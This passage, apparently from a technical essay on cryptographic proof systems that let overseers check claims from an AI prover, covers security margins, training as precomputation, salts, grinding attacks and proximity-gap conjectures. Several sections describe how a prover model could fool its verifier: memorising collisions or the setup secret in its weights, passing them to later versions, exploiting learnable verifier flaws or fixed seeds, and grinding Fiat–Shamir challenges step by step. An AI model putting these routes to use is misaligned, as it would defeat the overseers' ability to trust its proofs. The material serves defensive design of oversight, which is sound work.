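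| RSA-1024, forgery without padding | 2^80 to 2^65 | 15 | 6 |
| RSA-2048, the same | 2^112 to 2^90 | 22 | 9 |
| RSA-3072, the same | 2^128 to 2^105 | 23 | 10 |
| RSA-4096, the same | 2^144 to 2^119 | 25 | 11 |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 200–800 times faster | 8–10 | 3–4 |
| RSA-260, software for the main stage | About 10 times cheaper | 3 | 1.4 |

The RSA attack removes between 17% and 20% of the bits at every key size, and the attack on HAWK-256 removed about 40%. More computing power, however, gives an attacker the same number of extra bits whatever the target. A fixed margin for better algorithms could therefore be too small at larger sizes. If the argument has to withstand 2^77 hashes now and ten years of fivefold annual growth, it must withstand 2^100 hashes in total. Adding the 26 bits that HAWK lost gives 126, so a 256-bit hash would just be enough. But if a new attack can remove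 40% of the bits, the overseer needs about 167 bits of security, or a hash of at least 334 bits.

This has already happened to pairing-based proofs, many of which use an elliptic curve called BN254 that was designed to give about 128 bits of security. In 2016, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu improved the number field sieve for the finite fields that such curves map into, and estimates for BN254 fell to around 100 bits. Growth in computing power would take about twelve years to cause the same loss.

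These step counts are less precise than they look, because a step in one attack can take much more computing time than a step in another. By step count, the forgery attack on RSA-1024 takes 2^15, or about 33,000, times less work than factoring the key. But according to Хакер, the team's calculation took about 1,380 core-years, against an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 for factoring. This reduces the computing time by a factor of only 360 to 720, or about nine bits instead of fifteen.

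The RSA result also shows why even a loose reduction is useful. Engineers had estimated the security of RSA signatures from the computation needed to factor, but nobody had proved that a forger must be able to factor, and in this setting a forger didn't need to. The hash-tree argument's reduction rules out a similar attack that avoids the problem on which its security estimate is based.

Attackers can combine better algorithms with better engineering. Nadia Heninger, one of the researchers, told reporters that graphics chips and AI tools would "almost certainly" make the attack cheaper. In November, Google DeepMind announced further improvements that its AI agents had found while working with researchers from the same two institutions. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the agents improved the best known attack on 1,024-bit signatures 1,600-fold,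 or by about 10.6 bits. The agents also showed that fixed padding gives no extra protection if the attacker controls about half of the block to be signed. Attackers with many 1,024-bit keys to factor can share costs between them, and the agents made each additional key about 30 times cheaper to factor.

### When the margin has to hold

Soundness has to hold only until the verifier accepts, because breaking the assumption later doesn't undermine a session that has already ended. An overseer can use smaller parameters than someone encrypting medical records, which must stay secret for decades, provided nobody relies on the proof again after the assumption fails.

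A deadline can reduce the prover's budget further in the interactive hash-tree argument, where each session uses a fresh hash function. If the verifier abandons any session that lasts more than an hour, a prover with the entire training cluster can compute about 2^66 hashes, instead of the 2^77 it could compute in three months. The deadline adds 11 bits of security, provided that nothing the prover computed beforehand helps with the new function.

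One-message proofs don't have this protection, since a prover can work on one for years before sending it. They are also often kept in archives, and if the proof system is later broken, that casts doubt on any undated proofs.

The overseers can avoid this by publishing a hash of each proof when they accept it. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi did something similar on 30 November 2026, when he posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's unpublished lattice paper. Freedom Bunker reports that another user posted a title with that hash less than an hour later. To pass off a forged proof as one that the overseers accepted in 2026, a forger would need a second input with the same published hash. For an ideal 256-bit hash, finding one takes about 2^256 steps, compared with about 2^128 for a collision, where the attacker can choose both inputs. The date helps only if nobody, including the prover, already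 had the break in secret.

Proofs about other proofs cause a subtler problem. To avoid storing a long history, a system can prove each year that it has checked a proof of everything up to the previous year. Each new proof then shows only that an old proof exists which the verifier accepts. Once someone can forge old proofs, this is true whatever happened in the earlier years. Strengthening the hash function for new proofs doesn't help if they still accept old ones made with the weak function. The overseers would have to start again from records they had dated before the break.

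Long-lived keys give an attacker the most time. If the overseers publish the setup for a pairing-based argument in 2026 and use it until 2036, the secret τ has to withstand ten years of computing and mathematical progress. If computing grows fivefold each year, the final year accounts for about 80% of the total, so the setup's retirement date matters much more than its publication date.

Replacing keys regularly limits this risk. Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets people show they have passed a check without revealing who they are, is one of the few systems exposed to the new RSA attack. An attacker would need about 2^43 tokens signed with the same key, which Heninger compared to a day of Cloudflare's traffic, according to Хакер. Most versions of Privacy Pass change their keys often, which gives an attacker less time to collect the tokens and to use a forged one.

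## Training as precomputation

A deadline limits what a prover can compute during a session, but an AI prover starts every session with the results of months of computation stored in its weights. Cryptographers use the term "advice" for information that an attacker computes before an attack and uses during it, and they have proved bounds on how much advice of a given length can help. If training is a kind of precomputation and the weights are the advice, those bounds limit what a prover could gain from training.

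Definitions of security differ in how they treat advice. A uniform adversary is a single program that must work for every value of the security parameter, while a non-uniform adversary can have different advice for each value. The non-uniform definition limits the length of this advice but not the computation used to produce it. The polynomial-size provers in Barak and Goldreich's definition are non-uniform, so their theorem covers a prover with any weights. The theorem therefore has to assume that the hash function withstands attackers with equally good advice.

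### A collision that nobody knows

SHA-256 has many collisions, even among 64-byte inputs. A program could store one of these collisions in 128 bytes and print it instantly. Nobody knows how to write this program, but it exists. The same is true of any hash function with outputs of a fixed length, as Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*. If "collision-resistant" means that no efficient program outputs a collision, then no fixed hash function is collision-resistant.

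People actually mean that nobody knows such a program. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* says of SHA-512 that "no human being knows the algorithm, at least so far as we know". This is less reassuring when the prover is an AI, which could know an algorithm that no human does.

Rogaway shows that the puzzle disappears if we consider only uniform adversaries. A single program can contain only finitely many collisions, so it can't contain one for every output length. But an overseer uses one hash function with one output length, and a program can easily contain a collision for that function.

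The usual solution is a keyed hash function, like the one the verifier picks in its first message in the hash-tree argument. The key, which identifies the function, isn't secret, but the attacker learns it only when the attack begins. A stored collision works for one key, so if there are 2^128 keys, a program would need about 2^138 bits of data to store a collision for each.

However, the hash functions in common use don't have keys of this kind. The constant that starts off SHA-1, an older standard, doesn't look random, and NIST never claimed to have drawn it at random. Rogaway considers treating it as a randomly drawn key, but he prefers to keep the fixed function and change the theorem. Proving that a collision finder exists if a cheating prover exists is worthless for a fixed function, because a collision finder exists anyway. The theorem should instead give an explicit procedure for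 turning any cheating prover into a collision finder. Then anyone who has the means to cheat also has the means to find collisions, even if they don't understand how they cheat. Their means could be a sealed device or "having a brain in your head that does some task well".

The reduction for the hash-tree argument has this form because it only runs and rewinds the prover. If overseers had a copy of a cheating AI prover and knew one false statement it could prove, they could extract a collision without understanding its weights.

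In one-message arguments with a fixed hash function, a prover could store proofs of false statements as well as collisions. A false statement typically has some proof that the verifier would accept, and a short program could contain that proof. At 128 kilobytes per proof, a table of 2^44 bits could hold about 17 million of them. The overseer can prevent this by sending a random string with each question and requiring the prover to include it in every hash. This adds one message, and anyone who reads the proof later has to trust that the overseer drew the string at random and after the prover had done its precomputation.

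### How much a salt helps

A random string used in this way is called a salt, and it plays the same role as a key. To measure its effect, cryptographers use a two-stage model. In the first stage, an attacker with unlimited computing power studies the whole random oracle and writes down S bits of advice. In the second, it receives the advice and a random salt, and can put T questions to the oracle. Dodis, Guo and Katz (2017), in *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete*, prove that it finds a collision for that salt with probability at most about

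S/K + T²/M,

where K is the number of possible salts and M the number of possible outputs. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The first term corresponds to storing collisions for as many salts as will fit and hoping that the verifier draws one of those salts. The second is the chance of finding a collision by ordinary search. The proof shows that no attack does much better than these two. If one did, an encoder could use it to compress the oracle's table of answers. The encoder would write down the advice, run the attacker on many salts, and save space wherever the attacker finds two equal answers. But no encoder can compress a random table by more than a few bits, except with tiny probability.

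A trillion weights of 16 bits each hold about 2^44 bits. Suppose a prover with that much advice can compute 2^66 hashes in a one-hour session, as in the earlier example of a deadline. For a 256-bit hash, the bound is:

| Length of salt | From the advice | From the search |
|---|---|---|
| None | A collision is certain | Not needed |
| 64 bits | 2^−20 | 2^−124 |
| 128 bits | 2^−84 | 2^−124 |
| 256 bits | 2^−212 | 2^−124 |

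With a 256-bit salt, the advice makes no practical difference, and the deadline provides its full benefit.

Many protocols have no direct analysis of this kind. Dominique Unruh proposed a general method in 2007. It replaces the advice with an oracle whose answers an adversary has fixed in advance at P points, with an error of at most √(ST/2P). In the example, an error below 2^−40 would require P to be about 2^189. Unruh conjectured that far fewer points would be enough for a negligible error, but Dodis and colleagues disproved this by constructing an attack for which the error is at least ST/(24P). The method still works with long enough salts, but it gives weaker guarantees than a direct proof.

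The bound also assumes that the hash function processes its whole input at once. SHA-256 works in blocks, and *Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity* (Coretti, Dodis and colleagues, 2017) gives a better attack on salted functions that do so. The attack succeeds with probability about ST²/M, or 2^−80 in the example, but the colliding inputs are extremely long. *On Time Space Tradeoffs for Bounded Length Collisions in Merkle Damgard Hashing* (2022) studies collisions of at most B blocks, for which the best known use of advice succeeds with probability about STB/M. Hashing two labels and the salt at each node of a hash tree takes only a few blocks, so the advice adds less than 2^−140 to the probability of success. A verifier should therefore accept only inputs of the exact expected length.

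### Tables of walks

Pairing-based arguments usually have no equivalent of a salt. Everyone uses one of a few standard groups, so an attacker can study the group for years before the overseer publishes a setup. The best known way to exploit this developed from Martin Hellman's 1980 attack on ciphers.

Hellman wanted to reverse a function f without storing all of its values. Suppose that f takes 5 to 17, 17 to 3, 3 to 22 and 22 to 9. The attacker computes this chain in advance but stores only its two ends, 5 and 9, and would store only two numbers even if the chain had a million links. To find out which number f takes to 22, the attacker applies f to 22 and gets 9, the stored end of the chain. They then go back to 5 and apply f repeatedly until they reach 22. The number just before it is 3, which is the answer.

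Long chains tend to merge, so Hellman used many tables, each with a slightly different function. With N possible keys, his attack needs about N^(2/3) table entries and N^(2/3) steps for each key. For a 128-bit key, both numbers are about 2^85. Building the tables takes about 2^128 steps, as many as trying every key, but the attacker only has to do it once.

For discrete logarithms, the attacker walks through the group by multiplying the current element by a known power of g that depends only on that element, so walks that meet stay together. In advance, the attacker runs many walks from elements whose exponents it knows, and stores each walk's endpoint with its exponent. To find x from g^x, it starts a walk at g^x and keeps a running total of what it adds to the exponent. If the total is 49 when the walk reaches a stored endpoint with exponent 95, then x is 46.

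S walks of length T cover about S × T elements. A new walk of T steps has T chances to hit one of them, so in a group of size N it succeeds with good probability once

S × T² ≈ N.

The precomputation takes about S × T = N/T steps. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) analyses this attack for P-256, a standard elliptic curve with about 2^256 elements. *The Discrete Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2018) proves that no generic algorithm, one that works in any group, can do better by more than logarithmic factors. It also proves that the precomputation can't take far fewer steps. The known attacks relied on an idealised random function to direct the walks, and *A Fully-Constructive Discrete-Logarithm Preprocessing Algorithm with an Optimal Time-Space Tradeoff* (Rotem and Segev, 2022) removed that idealisation.

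The table applies the formulas to a group of size 2^256:

| Advice | Bits of advice | Steps during the attack | Steps beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2^128 | 0 |
| A trillion 16-bit weights | 2^44 | 2^106 | 2^150 |
| An exabyte of storage | 2^63 | 2^97 | 2^159 |
| The attack on P-256 | 2^86 | 2^86 | 2^170 |

Weights filled with perfect advice would cut the prover's work by a factor of about four million. The real reduction would be smaller, since each table entry takes up several hundred bits. But the precomputation would take 2^150 steps, and one of today's largest training runs performs about 2^89 operations. Even if each step took only one operation, the prover would need more than two quintillion such runs. After the precomputation, it would still need 2^106 steps, which is also infeasible.

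Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan's bound on precomputation limits what a real training run could achieve. With P steps beforehand and T steps during the session, a generic attack succeeds with probability at most about (PT + T²)/N. Suppose that P is 2^77, which would be a lot for a training run, and that T is 2^66. The chance of success is then at most about 2^−113, compared with 2^−124 without precomputation, and both are negligible. A step taken during training helps a generic attack about as much as a step taken during the session, but a training run has too few steps to give the attack a realistic chance.

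### What training is likely to store

The theorems therefore greatly underestimate the computation an attacker needs to find advice. Bernstein and Lange give an example with AES. If an attacker hashes two of the cipher's outputs together with a certain 192-bit string, the first bit of the result distinguishes AES from a random permutation with an advantage of about 2^−61, only about 16 times better than using no string. Finding that string by the best known method would take about 2^317 hashes.

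Using a large table also takes more resources than the theorems suggest. The formulas count a table lookup as one step, regardless of the table's size. Bernstein and Lange also measure attacks by hardware area multiplied by running time. By that measure, precomputation makes essentially no difference to the discrete logarithm attack, because the attacker could use the same area to run many walks in parallel.

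Training does not resemble either attack. Nobody trains a model to memorise the endpoints of walks on an elliptic curve. Storing them would not help with the tasks the model is trained on, and would take up capacity it needs for everything else. A prover that needed such a table would do better to compute it with an ordinary program and save it to disk. The advice we count should therefore include any storage the prover can access.

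Training is much better at teaching methods, which can be very short. The idea behind Mythos's attack on seven-round AES would probably fit on a page. The bounds for random oracles and generic groups don't cover such methods, because those idealised objects have no structure to exploit. A real hash function or group might have some, and a few thousand bits describing it could be more useful than an exabyte of walks.

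Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu address part of this gap in *The Structured Generic-Group Model*. They show that an algorithm that exploits structure in a fraction δ of the elements of a group of size N still takes about √N or 1/δ steps, whichever is smaller. An attack on a 256-bit group that takes only 2^60 steps would have to exploit structure in at least about one element in 2^60. This rules out attacks that depend on extremely rare coincidences, but a new insight could exploit structure in every element.

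In groups with known structure, precomputation has already led to practical attacks. In the 2015 Logjam attack, researchers spent a week on precomputation for one 512-bit prime and could then compute any discrete logarithm modulo that prime in about a minute. Many web servers were using the same prime. Pairing-based arguments use much larger fields, but they also share a few standard curves, so one precomputation would help an attacker against every system that uses the same curve.

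### Training against a published key

The theorems assume that the attacker finishes its advice before the verifier draws the key. This is too optimistic if an overseer publishes one hash key and uses it for a year while training continues. The weights can then come to depend on that key, which makes the keyed function no better than a fixed one. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards any trick that works only for the published key.

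The analysis can account for precomputation by counting all computing after publication as part of the attack. The prover might then have the 2^77 hashes of a whole training run instead of the 2^66 of a one-hour session. The overseer loses the protection of the deadline, but for a 256-bit hash that behaves like a random oracle, the prover's chance of finding a collision rises from 2^−124 to 2^−102, which is still tiny.

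A pairing-based setup is more fragile, because a single 32-byte secret, the number τ, breaks it completely. If the prover ever obtained τ, whether by mathematics or from a careless backup, it could pass it on to every later version in a code comment or a line of training data. A 128-byte hash collision would be just as easy to pass on, so limiting the size of the prover's memory does not protect against advice this short.

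Drawing a fresh key for every session is a good defence, and it is easy to do for hash trees. The verifier sends 32 random bytes, and anything the prover stored about earlier keys becomes useless. Most of the extra work falls on the prover, which can't reuse a tree it built for another session. In a pairing-based argument, replacing τ requires publishing a new list of group elements, often millions of them. It also leaves the group unchanged, so a table of walks would still work for the new τ. Overseers would have to change the group to make the table useless, and suitable curves take effort to find and implement safely.

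But fresh keys don't protect against a general method for finding collisions. Rogaway remarks that such a method for SHA-1 would probably work just as well if the function's starting constant were different. A prover that had learned a general method could wait for the verifier's key and then apply it. Training is more likely to produce methods than tables, so fresh keys deal with the less likely threat. They are still worth using, because they take little effort and the verifier doesn't need to know what the prover memorised.

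### The dispute over non-uniform security

Cryptographers have argued bitterly over whether a security proof should allow for non-uniform attackers, which are given advice they don't have to compute. In February 2012, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticised Mihir Bellare's 2006 security proof for HMAC, a widely used method of authenticating messages. One step of the proof replaces a random choice with the best possible one. The best choice must do at least as well as the average, and a non-uniform attacker can be given it as advice, but the proof provides no way to find it. Koblitz and Menezes called this a fundamental flaw.

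Bernstein (2012) collected the reactions in *The HMAC brawl*. Bellare strongly objected to the word "flaw". Yehuda Lindell wrote that there was "NO FLAW here whatsoever", since the proof was in the non-uniform model. He thought the critics didn't seem to know this. Jonathan Katz said he shared other researchers' concern that a major conference had invited Menezes to talk about his papers criticising provable security.

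Lindell was right that the step is valid in that model. Koblitz and Menezes then criticized the model itself, arguing in *Another look at non-uniformity* (2013) that it is "unnatural and undesirable" for security reductions meant to guide practice. They object that, under the theorem, a fast attack on HMAC implies only that a fast attack on the hash function exists, possibly one that nobody could find. The best attack that people could find on HMAC might therefore be much faster than the best one they could find on the hash function.

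To get a security level from the theorem, one also has to estimate how well the hash function resists attack. Bellare took the best attack to be trying every key, but the theorem requires an estimate that covers every attack that exists, including those people cannot find. Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that for any function with a 128-bit key, a fast attack almost certainly exists that succeeds with probability about 2^−64, although nobody will ever find it. Trying keys for the same short time would succeed with probability nearer 2^−128.

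Bernstein and Lange agreed about the numbers and showed that AES, P-256 and two other standard systems have the same problem. But they thought better definitions could save most of the proofs. They recommended measuring hardware area as well as time, and counting only attacks that somebody could feasibly construct. They emphasised that users of these systems had no reason to worry.

Others defend the non-uniform model because it covers real precomputation. Dodis and colleagues mention rainbow tables, which refine Hellman's idea and which attackers widely use to recover passwords. A proof that doesn't allow for advice would not cover such attacks. Cryptographers would also lose the security proofs for some protocols if they gave up non-uniform reductions. *On the Power of Nonuniformity in Proofs of Security* gives a protocol that has a non-uniform proof but can't have a uniform one of the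 usual black-box kind.

For an AI prover, Koblitz and Menezes's objection is a good reason to prefer arguments with explicit reductions, such as the hash-tree argument, which don't depend on unfindable advice. But a bound that holds for all advice is still useful because it applies whatever training put in the weights, and overseers can't read a trillion weights to find out what that was.

The extra protection adds little overhead where the bounds apply. For hashing, a 256-bit salt is enough. For discrete logarithms, a generic attacker with 2^44 bits of perfect advice would need about 2^128 steps in a group of size 2^300, the same number an attacker without advice would need in a 256-bit group. Keeping that number of steps against an attacker with an exabyte of advice would require a group of size about 2^319. Neither the salt nor the larger group would stop a prover that had learned a better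 algorithm in training.

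## Retries, grinding and the budget for soundness error

A prover with no attack on the hardness assumption and nothing useful in its weights can still get a false claim accepted by luck. The soundness error, ε, limits the chance of this in one attempt, however capable the prover is. But an AI prover may make billions of attempts, and each one carries the same risk.

### The bound for many attempts

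Let A₁ be the event that the prover gets a false statement accepted on its first attempt, A₂ the same for its second, and so on up to attempt k. The chance of at least one false acceptance is

Pr[A₁ or A₂ or … or A_k] ≤ Pr[A₁] + Pr[A₂] + … + Pr[A_k] ≤ kε.

The first inequality is the union bound. It holds whether or not the attempts are independent, because adding the probabilities can overcount overlaps but never undercount them. The second holds even if the prover studies all its earlier results before each new attempt, as long as the verifier makes new random choices each time, because ε bounds the success probability of every prover, including one with that experience. In an argument, the bound also needs a term for the chance that the prover breaks the hardness assumption. That chance depends mainly on the prover's computing power.

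If a model makes 10^9 attempts during training against a verifier with ε = 2^−40, then kε is about 0.0009. Even if every attempt is a false claim, the verifier has only about a 0.1% chance of accepting any of them. With ε = 2^−20, which seems safe for a single claim, the verifier could accept about 950 false claims on average.

The overseers don't know which statements are false, so they have to count every attempt, including discarded ones. If they ask for a thousand proofs of each claim and keep the first that passes, each claim can use as many as a thousand attempts.

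### Luck, flaws and reward

When a false proof passes by luck and earns a reward, training makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour. But the next session uses new random positions, so the same behaviour still succeeds with probability at most ε. Training may improve a poor cheating strategy, but it can't raise the chance of success in a session above ε. It may also lead the model to attempt false claims more often, especially if a rejected proof carries no penalty. The bound already accounts for this because it includes the number of attempts.

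A flaw in the verifier is different because a model can exploit it repeatedly. Suppose a model stumbles on a flaw once in ten million attempts. In a billion attempts, it would be rewarded for this about a hundred times and would probably start using the flaw deliberately. Its success rate could then rise from one in ten million to nearly 100%.

A single confirmed false acceptance is therefore alarming. In the training example, the probability of getting one by luck is about 0.1%. If the overseers initially put the chance of a flaw that training would find at 1%, the odds are now about eleven to one that a flaw caused the false acceptance. They can check by restoring the prover's saved state and running the session again with new challenges, because a false acceptance will probably recur if a flaw caused it and almost certainly won't if it was luck.

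All this assumes that the verifier draws fresh randomness for each check. Machine-learning engineers often fix the random seed of a training run to make it reproducible. If the verifier's positions come from that seed and are the same each time a question recurs, the model can learn them, and a false proof that once passed by luck can pass repeatedly.

### Public and private attempts

In a live session, the verifier receives every attempt and can limit their number. If the overseers suspend a prover after its first rejection, the chance that it ever gets a false claim accepted is at most ε, however many sessions are planned, because its first attempt to cheat either succeeds or ends the run. This rule suits a deployed prover that builds its proofs with a conventional program and should never fail to prove a true statement. It would be useless for Amit and colleagues' self-proving models,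 which often fail to prove correct answers.

The Fiat–Shamir transform takes this control away, because the prover gets its challenges from a hash function and sees them before it sends anything. If they aren't favourable, it can change something trivial, such as an unused leaf of the hash tree, and hash again, which is called grinding. The verifier receives one proof and can't tell how many attempts the prover made. The bound on the prover's chance of success therefore has to depend on the number of hashes instead of the number of sessions, which is why Micali stated his theorem in terms of queries to the oracle.

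With ε = 2^−40, a prover that gets one live attempt a second would need about 35,000 years to expect a success, while one that grinds at a billion hashes a second would need about 18 minutes. If a prover can compute 2^77 hashes, the equivalent of a large training run, the error per try has to be at most 2^−97 to keep its chance of success below one in a million.

After the transform, a proof that passes by luck will pass every time it is checked. A fresh salt from the overseer invalidates old proofs, but the prover can start grinding as soon as it receives the salt.

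### Grinding one round at a time

When the verifier sends several challenges in turn, the prover can grind for each one separately. This is like opening a combination lock that clicks when each digit is right. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, but a thief who can hear the clicks needs at most 40 tries.

Suppose a protocol has four rounds, and in each the prover sends a message and receives a random challenge. Each challenge has a 2^−16 chance of letting the prover cheat successfully from then on, so the chance of cheating over the four rounds is about 4 × 2^−16, or 2^−14. To reduce it, a designer runs eight copies in parallel and accepts only if all pass. In a live session, the chance of cheating in every copy is (2^−14)^8 = 2^−112.

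After the transform, the prover can proceed as follows:

1. It tries different first messages until the challenges are lucky in two of the eight copies. For two particular copies, this takes about 2^32 hashes.
2. It keeps that message and tries different second messages until two more copies are lucky.
3. It does the same in the third and fourth rounds, after which it has won all eight copies.

The total is about 4 × 2^32 = 2^34 hashes, or 17 seconds at a billion hashes a second. The attack actually takes slightly fewer, because any two of the remaining copies will do. In a live session the prover gets only one try at each round, so it can't collect its wins this way.

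The attack comes from Attema, Fehr and Klooß, in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*. They explain that if a protocol has μ challenges and interactive error ε, a prover that computes Q hashes can cheat with probability at most about Q^μ × ε. For the eight copies, this bound reaches 1 at 2^28 hashes, so it is not overly pessimistic.

They also prove that the loss is far smaller for special-sound protocols, which are a large class. In these protocols, anyone who has accepting answers to enough different challenges, arranged in a tree, can compute a solution to the problem in the statement. The prover's chance of cheating is at most (Q + 1) × ε, regardless of the number of rounds. Running such a protocol in parallel copies can remove this advantage. The designer in the example would do better to run one copy and draw each challenge from a much larger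 set. If the chance of a lucky challenge were 2^−114 per round, the interactive error would again be 2^−112, but for a special-sound protocol grinding would take around 2^112 hashes. Attema and colleagues note that designers who apply the transform to such protocols mostly ignore the loss.

### Soundness that survives grinding

The interactive error is therefore the wrong number to quote for a one-message proof. Cryptographers use two stronger notions.

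*State-restoration soundness* gives the prover the same power as grinding. The prover may, up to Q times, return the verifier to any earlier point in the conversation, send a different message and receive a new random challenge. The error is the prover's maximum probability of reaching a complete conversation that the verifier accepts for a false statement.

*Round-by-round soundness* is usually easier to calculate. The designer gives a rule that marks each partial conversation as doomed or not. The rule has to meet three conditions:

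- For a false statement, the conversation is doomed at the start.
- If it is doomed, then whatever the prover sends next, the verifier's challenge rescues it with probability at most ε.
- The verifier rejects every complete conversation that is still doomed.

To cheat, the prover needs a rescue in some round. Each hash gives it one chance, which succeeds with probability at most ε. By the same union bound used for sessions, a prover with Q hashes cheats with probability at most about Qε. Since 2^34 hashes are enough to break the eight-copy protocol, its round-by-round error can't be much below 2^−34. That figure is a far better measure of the protocol's security than 2^−112.

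### Making each try more expensive

Designers can also slow grinding down with a proof-of-work puzzle, which engineers confusingly call "grinding" too. Before it can compute a challenge, the prover has to find a number that, when hashed with the messages so far, gives an output beginning with g zero bits. This takes about 2^g hashes, and the verifier can check the answer with one. An honest prover solves the puzzle once, but a cheating prover has to solve it again for every set of challenges it tries, so the puzzle adds g bits of security.

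An honest prover needs about a million hashes to solve a 20-bit puzzle, which is negligible next to the rest of its work. A 40-bit puzzle takes about a trillion hashes, or 18 minutes at a billion per second. Each extra bit doubles the work, so puzzles can replace only a modest part of the security margin.

In a protocol with several rounds, the placement of the puzzles also matters. A 20-bit puzzle before each of the four challenges in the example would raise the number of hashes the attack needs from 2^34 to about 2^54. With a puzzle before only the last challenge, the prover could win three copies in the first round instead of two and leave only one for the end. The attack would then take at most about 2^48 hashes.

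Puzzles add nothing to statistical soundness in a live session, where the prover can't see a challenge and then take back its message.

### How hash-based systems set their budgets

A lot of money depends on soundness in the Ethereum blockchain. Its developers want computers on the network to check a short proof that each block of transactions is valid instead of rerunning the transactions. An attacker who could forge a proof could create tokens from nothing. In July 2025, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked for 128 bits of security in the long term but said it would accept 100 for the first months. It also wanted proofs of at most 300 KiB. These demands conflict because the simplest way to increase security is to reveal more of the hash tree, which makes the proof longer.

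Such systems usually replace the PCP with a Reed–Solomon code. The prover writes its record as a polynomial of degree below d and commits to the polynomial's values at n points. The rate is ρ = d/n, so at rate ½ the committed string is twice as long as the record. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at fewer than d points, so any change to the record alters more than a fraction 1 − ρ of the string.

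The verifier must check that the committed string is close to such a codeword. If the string differs from every codeword in more than a fraction δ of its places, each random query misses the problem with probability at most about 1 − δ, and s queries all miss it with probability at most about (1 − δ)^s. Designers want δ to be as large as possible so that they need fewer queries. It can't usefully exceed 1 − ρ, which coding theorists call capacity, because a polynomial of degree below d can pass through any d points, so every string is within that distance of some codeword.

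To save work, the verifier picks a random number ζ from q possibilities and tests the combination u + ζv, rather than testing the prover's strings u and v separately. A cheating prover can always arrange to pass this test for one value of ζ. It chooses that value, ζ₀, along with a string v that is far from every codeword and a codeword c, and sets u = c − ζ₀v. If the verifier picks ζ₀, the combination equals c and passes. Soundness requires that such values be rare.

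A proximity gap is a theorem that they are. It states that if u + ζv is within δ of a codeword for more than a few values of ζ, then u and v must themselves be close to codewords, in the same places. By 2023, mathematicians had proved this for δ up to the Johnson radius, 1 − √ρ, and conjectured that it held all the way to capacity. The table shows how much the conjecture was worth at rate ½, leaving out puzzles and the error from the choice of ζ:

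| Value of δ | Bits per query | Queries for 100 bits | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (only one codeword can be this close) | 0.42 | 241 | 309 |
| 29% (Johnson radius) | 0.5 | 200 | 256 |
| 50% (capacity) | 1 | 100 | 128 |

Many designers assumed the conjecture and halved the number of queries. This made the soundness error depend on the prover's intelligence again. A proven bound on luck holds against any prover, but a clever prover might break the conjectured one by finding strings u and v with many unlucky values of ζ. The prover could reuse those strings, so this would be a learnable flaw.

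### The conjectures that fell

In November 2025, three papers disproved versions of the conjecture within a week. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) refuted three conjectures that reached up to capacity, including the original one, and proposed modified versions. It lists FRI, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR as families of proof systems whose security or efficiency relied on such claims. *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (Diamond and Gruen, 2025) refuted the original conjecture using codes whose rates shrink toward zero, whereas engineers use fixed rates. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) improved the proven bounds below the Johnson radius and gave negative results at or beyond it.

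According to *Proximity Gaps*, an explanation by the proof-system auditing firm zkSecurity, moving to parameters with proven security roughly doubles proof size and verification time but hardly affects the prover. Moving to the nearest parameters that nobody has refuted adds only 2–3%. This suggests that, if the revised conjectures are true, deployed systems were only a few bits less secure than claimed.

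In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025) warned on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation that systems advertised as having 100 bits of security might really have 80. The provable figure can be even lower. With 80 queries at rate ½ and a 20-bit puzzle, a system has 100 bits under the old conjecture, but only 60 that anyone could prove in 2025. The lower figure doesn't mean that anyone knew of a 2^60-step attack.

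Kadianakis concluded that counting provable bits was the only reasonable course. The Foundation asked teams for 100 provable bits and proofs of at most 600 KiB by the end of May 2026, then 128 provable bits and proofs of at most 300 KiB by the end of the year. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) later moved the final deadline to early December and asked for a written argument that the whole system is sound, because parts that are each sound may not fit together safely.

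### The 2026 results

The Foundation also launched the Proximity Prize for settling what remained of the conjectures, and Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) surveyed the problems in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*. In an early negative result, *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*, Kambiré (2026) worked out a sketch by two other researchers to show that for some codes of length n, proximity gaps fail at a distance from capacity proportional to 1/log n.

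In August, the Ethereum Foundation invited people to use AI agents on one specific case. Its *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) describes a public leaderboard for the best proven bound, with a target of 128 bits. The kernel of the Lean proof assistant, a small trusted program, checks every submission, so nobody has to trust the agents.

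In September, mathematicians using AI tools proved much of what designers had hoped for. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) explain the results in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*. Brakensiek, Chen, Putterman, Zhang and Zheng showed how to find all codewords near a given string, at any fixed distance short of capacity, for fields that meet a size condition. Jeronimo (2026) then extended the method to proximity gaps in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*. The papers were so dense that Harsha and colleagues, who are specialists, needed several long conversations with Claude to understand them.

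The new theorems don't contradict the disproofs. Jeronimo fixes a gap γ between δ and capacity and lets the code grow longer, while in Kambiré's examples the gap shrinks as the code grows. For a fixed γ, Jeronimo bounds the chance of an unlucky ζ by

n^C / q,

where C depends on γ. For a code with n = 2^20 over a field with about 2^128 elements, this bound is useless if C is 6.4 or more. Jeronimo doesn't claim that the constants are practical, or that the theorem identifies the largest safe δ. It makes the revised conjectures more credible, but a designer who wants provable bits at today's field sizes still has to stay near the Johnson radius.

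### Choosing the soundness error

Different claims can have different error limits, as long as the expected total stays within the budget. A false acceptance in training usually costs one wrong reward, so the 0.1% risk in the earlier example may be fine. For 10,000 critical claims, ε = 2^−80 would add a risk of only about 2^−67. For each class of claims, the overseers can choose ε as follows:

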